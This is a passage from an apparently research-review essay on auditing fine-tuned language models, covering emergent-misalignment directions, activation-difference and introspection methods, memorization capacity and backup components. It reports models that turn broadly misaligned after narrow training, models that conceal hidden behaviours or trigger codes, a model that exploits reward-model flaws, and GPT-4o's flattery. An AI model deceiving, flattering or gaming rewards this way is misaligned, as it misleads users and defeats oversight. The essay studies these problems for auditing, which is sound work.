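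Removal during fine-tuning also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, which may be why the misalignment didn't spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. It also covers only one model, which had already been through chat training, so it doesn't show when the structure first formed.

The persona component made up 0.3% of the weight update by squared size, and subtracting it from the finished update had no useful effect. Forbidding weight changes along the directions also did not prevent misalignment (fourth row of the table). A direction that summarizes what happens in the activations therefore does not identify the weight changes that produced it.

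### Directions that fail to match

The claim that different fine-tunes converge on one direction rests mainly on datasets that resemble each other. Soligo's team had found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions, but Li and colleagues point out that the medical, financial and sports datasets behind this result all consist of people asking for advice. They tested other formats, for example by rewriting medical advice as code that returns the same harmful answer. Their datasets included unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which can also cause emergent misalignment.

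| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

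The aesthetic preferences matched medical advice closely in chat format but not at all as code, although their content was the same. A universal direction should not depend on format in this way. The advice and chat versions also caused more misalignment than the code versions, with an average difference of 52.5%.

Some of these comparisons weaken the convergence claim less than others. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and Nadaf measured 0.11 for a stricter baseline built from random adapters. The cosine of 0.46 between the two medical versions is well above both, so their directions have something in common. A direction computed from a code-trained model's answers may also mix the code format with the misalignment, which would lower the similarity even if the misaligned part were the same.

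Li and colleagues' removal test is stronger evidence against a universal misalignment direction. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. An auditor who relied on a universal direction would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. The test compares only these three conditions in one model, so it shows that transfer can fail but not how often it does.

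### Distance to the training data

Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on distance instead of a universal direction. They averaged the base model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts to get a center. A new prompt's distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activation and that center. The closer a prompt is to the center, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer should be.

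They tested this on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the score always falls as distance grows. For the base models' own answers it was only −0.07, so the pattern comes from fine-tuning.

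The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the best layer for each combination. Averaging hides much of the variation between prompts, so predictions for single prompts are probably worse. In the three advice datasets, but not the insecure-code data, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues independently found that activations from before fine-tuning can predict alignment scores afterwards, which supports the general idea.

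Distance also provides a test of the persona account. If fine-tuning only switched on an evil character, a fine-tuned model should misbehave on the same prompts as a base model instructed to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between misbehavior and distance averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 under an evil system prompt. However, the correlations under the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so in one model misbehavior followed a similar pattern in both cases.

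When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a prompt, its meaning stayed almost the same, but the average evil score could move by dozens of points, and distance did not predict whether it would rise or fall. A new direction, fitted to the scores of a particular fine-tuned model, was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. Li and colleagues therefore reject a single direction for all fine-tunes but still use one for each. They tested the fitted direction only as a predictor, so it does not yet explain how the model produces its answers.

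The two accounts may be compatible. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) argues that features overlap, so training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbors in proportion to their similarity. If training pushes activations by 10 units along one feature's direction, a harmful feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it gains 4 units. A dataset in another format would strengthen different features, and so might strengthen different harmful neighbors. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the training examples closest to toxic features, misalignment fell by 34.5%.

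### Sensitivity to response length

Rao and colleagues raise a different doubt. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

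The artifact therefore affected the cure, but the original misalignment appeared with or without it. The artifact still matters for single-direction explanations, because a vector computed from two sets of answers will include any difference in their lengths. Nadaf's method avoids this problem by having the model read identical answers twice.

Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm an earlier report that a rank-1 adapter's vectors turn sharply at the point in training when misalignment appears. They saw one such turn at around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior, and the vectors turned many times in later training phases. Even if the adapter's direction is the mechanism, an auditor cannot yet tell from its movement during training when the behavior changed.

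### Causing the behavior and accounting for it

The evidence that one vector can cause broad misalignment is strong. Rank-1 adapters, single persona features and Nadaf's extracted structure all cause it, while random controls do not. A direction taken from a fine-tuned model can also remove much of that model's misbehavior. The evidence that one direction works for every fine-tune is much weaker, and Li and colleagues' results are direct evidence against that claim.

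Neither intervention can show that the vector is a complete explanation. If it were, adding it to the base model should reproduce the fine-tuned model's behavior on each prompt. At the highest strength that kept answers coherent, Nadaf's steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions, by an average of 36 percentage points. A lower strength could match the fine-tuned model's average rate of misalignment without matching its pattern across questions.

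An adapter on one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct can cause emergent misalignment, but steering with the average of that layer's activation shifts reproduces the effect only partly. Steering strongly enough to match the adapter's level of misalignment makes the model less coherent.

Removal experiments also leave some misalignment behind. Removing the medical model's own direction eliminated 71% of its misalignment in Li and colleagues' test, and Nadaf's removal after training eliminated 36%. Reverting a few shared attention heads was similarly incomplete. Weakening some persona features works better, and in Gemma 2 9B, weakening one brought misalignment close to 1% in all three domains. But subtracting a fixed amount of a feature can push a model past its original state, which would also suppress misbehavior from other causes. Resetting the feature to its base-model value on the same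 text would more cleanly test what fine-tuning changed.

For now, the most defensible account of a typical case is one direction plus an unexplained remainder of unknown length.

### The base model interprets the vector

The feature that made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned is one of about 262,000 in a dictionary, so identifying it takes 18 bits. The description can be this short only because the base model can already produce cruel plans and cynical phrases, just as it can already do the arithmetic that a 13-parameter math update relies on. Random features take as many bits to identify but rarely cause misalignment.

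A faithful explanation would have to show how the base model's later layers turn the vector into a plan for robbing a bank, and why some questions trigger this behavior and others do not. None of these studies has done this. An auditor who only wants to detect or suppress the behavior may not need to know how the base model produces it.

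## Short verbal descriptions recovered from a fine-tuned model

An auditor would most like the explanation to be a sentence, such as "someone trained this model on risky financial advice, and it now recommends risks of every kind". At 2 bits per character, the rate assumed earlier for compressed text, a 100-character sentence takes about 200 bits, roughly the size of the 13-parameter math update. Two methods from 2025 produce such sentences without access to the training data.

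### The Activation Difference Lens

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this shift to work out what the training was about. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and looks only at the first five tokens of each. For each position j, it computes

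δⱼ = the average over all samples of (hⱼ, fine-tuned − hⱼ, base),

where h is the activation at the middle layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves five vectors that describe a constant shift.

Patchscope is one way to read these vectors. Its prompt lists pairs of identical tokens (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. The method replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ, and the model continues the pattern with the words the vector most resembles. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, those words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

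The other way is to steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector at every position, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent, while the model answers unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model promoted high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of organism.

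### From readings to a sentence

A GPT-5 agent turned these readings into a description of the training objective. In some runs it could also send a few prompts to both models. A second language model, which knew the true objective, graded the description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
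| Chat access only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent therefore identified the broad objective more than twice as often and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is sensitive to small changes because the rate without the lens was only 1%. With a weaker agent, the lens raised the share at grade 4 or higher tenfold, from 6% to 60%.

Grade 2 is also easy to reach. For a model taught false facts about baking, it requires identifying only the subject, while higher grades require specific claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. The lens usually revealed the topic of the training but much less often what the model had learned.

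*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reran the audit on three harmful-advice versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The lens averaged 3.55. Two methods that train a language model to put activations into words averaged 3.18 and 2.67, and an agent with only chat access averaged 1.80.

### Overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant shift toward that subject lowers the training loss, and the data contains no examples on other subjects where the shift would raise it.

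To test this, they reset each fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ to their base-model values. This made all three models worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at it, but resetting activations along control directions had a similar effect.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of pretraining text. Adding a tenth as much pretraining text as false-fact text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2. The models still learned the false facts, though less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

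In models trained on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace but left most of the misalignment in place. But when Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used training data that was half ordinary chat in *Activation Oracles*, only one of their models still showed emergent misalignment.

When the behavior survives mixing, the description "trained on bad medical advice" is still as true of the model and as short as before, but it is harder to recover. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that narrow training makes a description easy to find than that it makes the description short.

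### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues train the model to describe its own update. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, requires many fine-tuned models whose changes are already known. For the main test, they made 4,760 rank-1 updates like the one that produced the basketball model, each with a hidden topic and a three-digit trigger code.

They then trained one further LoRA adapter, A, on 4,660 of these updates. At each step, they added A to a fine-tuned model, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted A to make the correct answer more likely. In symbols, A minimizes the average of

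−log p(yᵢ | q; W + ΔWᵢ + A),

where q is the question, ΔWᵢ is one of the updates and yᵢ is its topic. The updates themselves stay fixed, so A has to learn a way of reading that works for all of them.

On the 100 updates held out from training, the answers for Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, although the question never included the code. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, and on updates of higher rank than it had trained on. It did noticeably worse on full fine-tuning for Qwen3-4B but remained strong for Gemma3-4B. A separate adapter, trained to recover the headline behind 100 made-up news stories, scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

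But each adapter could describe only the kind of change it was trained on. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news updates, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics.

When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Yet the code is the shorter part of the explanation, since it takes only about 10 bits to specify, while picking one topic out of 4,760 takes about 12. Goel and colleagues suggest that reporting a topic only requires activating a behavior the update already contains, whereas reporting a trigger requires working backwards from a detector to the input it detects, which may be much harder.

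### Later adapters and readers

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the narrowness by training an adapter on about 600 models with six kinds of behavior, and by adding a stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that they have learned not to admit. With ten guesses per model, an agent with access to the adapter identified the behavior in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

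Another model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The adapter named 16 of its 52 behaviors but never the goal behind them. An auditor would most want to know that goal, because it would reduce the list of 52 to a single sentence. The adapter also has a high false-positive rate. It tends to report the behaviors it was trained on even in models that lack them.

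*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) tried to prevent such inventions by including empty and random updates in training, with "nothing new" as the correct answer. The reader has to describe arbitrary new facts and behaviors, and the fine-tuned model had demonstrably learned every fact in the data. On unseen updates to Qwen3-14B, the reader correctly described 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviors at least once in 100 attempts.

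The correct description was 0.1255 nats per token more predictable with the matching update than with another update of the same type. This is about 0.18 bits per token, or fewer than 4 bits for a 20-token description. The reader gets some information from the weights, but far too little to single out the right sentence.

### What a correct sentence leaves out

The lens and Diff Interpretation Tuning are both scored on whether they name the right topic or behavior. A description such as "trained on risky financial advice" in effect summarizes the training recipe and, like the recipe, doesn't describe a mechanism. Intervening by steering with δⱼ tests what the vector does, but it doesn't test the description, which contains no claim about the vector.

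A method can produce much the same sentence without looking inside the model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and summarize the differences. The language model described a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice as giving unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. On new prompts, this description always identified the right model when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of them. The comparison also showed that the fine-tuned model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a much more common change that a sentence about bad advice would omit.

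A short sentence can describe a mechanism. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed one-line explanation was that the model first identifies Texas and then names its capital. When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention could have refuted the explanation. Neither Minder's team nor Goel's tested its sentences this way.

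Natural language autoencoders, one of the methods in the later audit, do have a built-in test. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld object that success only shows that the words identify the activation, much as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that the test does not penalize false claims added to a description. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behavior but also adds more unsupported details.

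Some causal evidence supports the method. In one experiment, its developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the internal state to the output, but argue that the results don't establish what the state is, since a belief and a mere disposition toward a certain output could respond in the same way.

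### Narrow models and broad post-training

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. They found no clear trace of chat training when they applied the lens to three models. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. Less narrow training, which adapted three models to interpret medical, food or satellite images, left only faint traces.

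Another experiment compared organisms taught false facts with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent identified the false-fact training about as well as before. A description can therefore capture the last, narrow stage of training and miss the much broader stage before it.

Results from model organisms built around a single fact or habit probably make explanations look shorter than they would be for an ordinary chat model. If thousands of training examples share one theme, naming the theme accounts for much of what they have in common. Chat training has no such theme, and in the crosscoder study of Gemma 2 2B, it took about 1,600 features to close half the gap in predictions at the start of a response.

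The closest thing to a realistic test so far uses 213 fine-tuned models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how each model had become safer or riskier, often as a side effect, and trained adapters to report the change. On unseen models and unseen categories of harm, a standard adapter averaged 35.3 on a combined measure of accuracy, barely above the 33.7 scored by always giving the most common answer. A new design that processes the base model's computation and the update separately reached 41.3. The 213 models were themselves made by adding adapters to finished chat models, so the test does not cover full post-training.

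A test on broad post-training would need a list of known changes, which nobody has for an existing chat model. A developer could create one by planting several dozen documented changes in an otherwise ordinary training mix and training a second copy without them. The score would have to count missed changes as well as false ones. Kempf and colleagues measure how often a description applies and how often it is right when it does, but only for the differences a method proposes, so their measures don't count missed changes. Running a method on empty and random updates would show how often it reports changes that didn't happen, and comparing it with methods that use only the model's outputs would show how much access to the weights helps.

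The test should also vary the length of the description. An auditor could submit one sentence, then ten, then a thousand, and the experimenters could measure how well each description helps a reader predict the fine-tuned model's behavior on new prompts. The results would trace a rate-distortion curve for verbal descriptions. To make this a test of faithful explanations, the auditor would also have to name an internal cause in each sentence and predict what happens when someone changes it.

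## Arguments that some learned behaviors are irreducibly distributed

For some fine-tuning changes, such a curve might improve only slowly, with each added sentence helping the reader a little and no short description doing well. A behavior is irreducibly distributed if it has no short faithful description, however the model is divided into parts. A change can involve many weights and still have a short description, as a rank-1 update does when it changes every weight in a matrix by a one-line formula. The arguments that some behaviors are irreducibly distributed concern stored facts, overlapping features, backup components and the nature of complex systems.

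### Stored facts

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 10,000 unrelated facts, each pairing a name with a code chosen at random from 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities. If the receiver already has the names, each code takes 20 bits to specify, so the whole list takes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. By the same counting argument as for random ten-digit numbers, fewer than one in a million such lists can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

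Tolerating errors helps only in rough proportion. If each answer is one of M equally likely codes and a share D of the answers may be wrong, the theoretical minimum is

log₂ M − H(D) − D log₂(M − 1) bits per fact,

where H(D) is the coin uncertainty from the rate-distortion formula. Allowing a tenth of the answers to be wrong lowers the cost from 20 to 17.5 bits per fact. Allowing half to be wrong lowers it to 9, which still leaves 90,000 bits for the list.

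*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much content of this kind a network can hold. The researchers trained models on sequences of random tokens, which have no general pattern to learn. If a trained model can encode such a sequence in fewer bits than the sequence's randomness requires, the model must have stored the difference. They enlarged the training set until the total stored information stopped growing, and took that total as the model's capacity.

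Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* Each of their sequences had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, for a total of 704 bits.

| What was trained | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|
| Small GPT-style models from scratch, 16-bit weights | 3.51 |
| The same, 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Full fine-tuning of a 2.2-million-parameter model | 3.95 |
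| Rank-16 LoRA on all matrices of that model | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 LoRA on its MLPs | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on its attention matrices | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all matrices of that model | 2.39 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) | 2.0 to 2.5 |

Doubling the precision of the weights added only 9% to the capacity, so a file's size greatly overstates how much it can store. Capacity also depends on where an adapter sits. The MLP and attention adapters in the table have nearly the same number of parameters, but the MLP adapter stored 51% more per parameter. The amount stored was still rising in many adapters when training ended, so the true capacities are probably higher. The figures also vary with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers.

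At 2 bits per parameter, storing the 10,000 facts takes about 100,000 trained parameters. A rank-1 adapter on one large matrix has 8,192 parameters, so it could hold about 800 of the facts. The 13-parameter math update has 208 bits, which could hold only ten facts even with a perfect code. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 80 million bits, enough for 4 million such facts.

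Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove a law that separates stored content from other gains. On average, the number of bits that fine-tuning saves on a new query equals

bits stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as what format an answer should have. Decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best use of what it has stored. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with random two-digit codes, the base model needed an average of 9.1 bits to encode a code, although a uniform guess among two-digit codes needs only 6.6. Prior repair could therefore save 2.5 bits per code, because the model can learn the format without storing any codes. To save the remaining 6.6 bits, the model has to store each code separately.

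The mechanism of recall may be simple even if its contents are not. "The model looks up the name and writes the code stored for it" could describe how the model recalls all 10,000 facts. Experimenters could test this account without listing any codes, by copying the internal representation of one name into a run on another name and checking whether the model gives the first name's code. The account is short because it leaves the codes in the weights. An explanation that had to predict each answer without using the weights would need all 200,000 bits, and under surprise accounting a lookup table of that size could be the best explanation.

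An auditor needs the contents when particular entries are dangerous, such as private medical records, a false drug dosage or a list of customers whom the model treats differently. Someone who knows which entry to check can ask the model, but this doesn't help with entries nobody knows to ask about. For example, Tan and colleagues planted secrets such as the code for "user80400" among ordinary questions about personnel records, and an auditor who had never heard of that user would have no reason to ask about it.

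### Overlapping features

Because features in superposition have overlapping directions, an update that strengthens one feature also shifts the activations along many others.

When fine-tuning changes one feature, the small shifts it causes in other features can add up to a large change. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. Suppose a layer of width 3,584 represents 100,000 features in random directions, and fine-tuning adds 10 units along one of them. A typical other feature then shifts by 10/√3,584 ≈ 0.17 units, but the squares of these shifts add up to about 2,790, compared with 100 for the intended feature. By this measure, an account that mentions only the intended feature leaves out nearly all of the change.

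However, a receiver who knows the features' directions can calculate all 100,000 side effects from one short statement, because each shift is proportional to that feature's similarity to the intended one. Minegishi and colleagues found evidence for this rule in Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Features linked to data that causes emergent misalignment were more similar to harmful features than features linked to harmless data were. Filtering the training data by this similarity worked better than using a language model as judge.

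The rule gives the immediate shifts but not their consequences. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so most shifts may have no effect while a few push a feature past its threshold. The shifts that matter may also differ from prompt to prompt. If thousands of small shifts jointly produced a behavior in this way, an accurate explanation might have to include them all.

Overlap alone doesn't show that a behavior is irreducibly distributed. In Braun and colleagues' toy network, each neuron served several functions, but splitting the weights into components still gave roughly one component per function. The behavior looked irreducible only when described neuron by neuron.

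### Backup components

Researchers test explanations by removing parts of a network, but other parts may then compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the predicted word's score. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading word's score and now lowered it less.

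In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalization, a step that divides an activation by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. The amount of repair varied so much between prompts that Rushing and Nanda doubted the effect had a single clear explanation.

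The theoretical paper *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) derives redundancy from the layered structure of the training data and predicts that larger models and more complex reasoning will increase it. On this view, a model stays misaligned unless alignment training replaces every possible way of implementing a harmful capability, so an explanation of only one of them would be of little use.

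The best-studied backups are in GPT-2's circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full model scores the right name 2.57 units above the wrong one. Removing the three heads that mainly write the name changes that gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

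Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can miss a backup completely, because a perfectly dormant backup, like an irrelevant head, has no effect there. They therefore compare how much damage removing each remaining head does before and after they remove the known heads. Ranking heads by the increase in damage identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

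An explanation can include backups and still be short. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so naming the three main heads takes about 19 bits and naming the eight backups takes another 42. Adding the heads selected by Gong and colleagues' method cut a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The remaining gap could come from other heads, from MLPs or from many small effects. Haseeb and Tahir found misalignment after reverting five heads, and running the same method with those heads already reverted might show whether a few others had taken over.

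Self-repair may also follow a simpler rule than Rushing and Nanda expected. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied those neurons' signal gradually instead of deleting it, and modeled the contribution of each later unit as

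contribution = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model, which works against the correct verdict, and +0.5 when the signal disappears. The same linear function of λ gives both values, although the change can look as if the unit has started compensating for the lost signal.

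Of the 81 units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and the fitted lines predicted held-out measurements fairly well. The weights alone partly predicted which slopes would be large. Seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2's name circuit followed the same law, so some supposedly dormant backups may have been active from the start. The main experiments cover only one task and a single output token, but in that setting a few numbers per unit are enough to describe the repair.

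Some apparent redundancy comes from the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped the models copy words from other groups. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Describing every circuit separately would have lengthened the explanation without adding a mechanism.

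Other redundancy is just repetition. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that removing a third feature from the same biological pathway added almost nothing to the effect of removing the first two. GPT-2's backups show the opposite pattern, where removing components together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition makes explanations easier to shorten, because an account of two features already covers most of what the third does.

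### The complex-systems critique

In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to the search for small mechanisms in general. They compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, where many weak, nonlinear connections produce behavior that a few parts in isolation would not show. Meteorologists don't predict storms by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by measuring each neuron's contribution.

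Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They add that compression loses the edge cases, where the risks often are.

The evidence for these arguments is that several methods have performed poorly. In one case, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In another case, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. These failures show that the methods were weak or incomplete, but a better method might still find a short explanation.

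For whole models, Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about length fits the theorem that an exact explanation can't be shorter than the shortest program for the model. Their argument is much weaker for fine-tuning. If a much smaller update can produce nearly the same change, the original update's size is no evidence that the change needs a long explanation. Zhu and colleagues found such updates for several tasks. By Hendrycks and Hiscott's reasoning, these changes might have short explanations, at least for a receiver who already has the base model.

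They do accept some short accounts. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as directions in activation space, and uses them to control traits like honesty. Their objection is therefore to building explanations up from neurons and circuits. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that mechanisms span several levels and that none of these is the only mechanistic one. If so, a causal account in terms of directions can be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons.

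In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the claim that faithful explanations become uselessly complex as systems grow. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show how long the explanations will be, since a table of a million random entries is also deterministic and has no short description. Potts also concedes that interpretability has no clear safety success yet. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, developers found and fixed the problem, as far as the public knows, without identifying a circuit.

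Other researchers accept the comparison with complex systems but still think interpretability can produce useful knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the field as an attempt at "the biology of AI", useful even if models are too complex for anyone to understand fully. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also treat networks as complex systems and propose principles for combining local findings into cumulative knowledge of their mechanisms.

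The critics are right that much of the field assumes that the explanations it is looking for exist. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the field's working assumptions that networks implement algorithms with some human-understandable description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the similar idea that networks contain implicit explanations people can extract, and they call it a hypothesis.

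### What would establish irreducibility

A behavior is irreducibly distributed only if no choice of parts gives a short account of it, so a failed search with one method is weak evidence. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a circuit involved in representing whether something is alive from each of four models, then ran the same search on the rest of the network. The circuits they found had almost no faithfulness. The researchers caution that a different objective, a different dataset or a much larger set of connections might still reveal a backup circuit.

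Nobody can give a general proof that some learned behaviors are irreducibly distributed, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest description. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues note that compression programs only approximate that length.

Experimenters can establish a minimum length for explanations of content they planted themselves. If they choose 10,000 facts at random and confirm that the model has stored them, any complete account of its answers almost certainly needs about 200,000 bits. That length doesn't prove that the facts are entangled, because the model might keep them in an orderly table whose entries an auditor could read separately.

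An exhaustive search can also rule out short accounts that use one kind of part, such as heads. Checking every set of five heads that Haseeb and Tahir could have chosen would take about 1.7 years at a thousand tests per second. If most of the misbehavior remained whichever five heads were reverted, no five-head account would be adequate by that test, though a short account in terms of directions or dictionary features might still exist.

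To get the best available evidence on ordinary updates, researchers could measure how accuracy improves with length for explanations built from attention heads, from dictionary features and from weight components, each under several kinds of intervention. If accuracy rose only slowly in every case, the claim that the learned behavior is irreducibly distributed would be much more credible.

The researchers would also have to show that their methods can find a short mechanism when there is one. Makou and colleagues ran a related control in which they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then confirmed by removing components that the rules used different ones. Their method detected the difference, which makes its failure to find separate mechanisms for common and rare words more informative. A similar control for fine-tuning would be to plant a simple mechanism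 in a model of the same size and check whether the methods recover it.

### Where the case is strongest and weakest

The case for long explanations is strongest when fine-tuning teaches many unrelated facts, because the minimum length then depends on the number of facts. But this argument applies only to explanations that must state the facts themselves.

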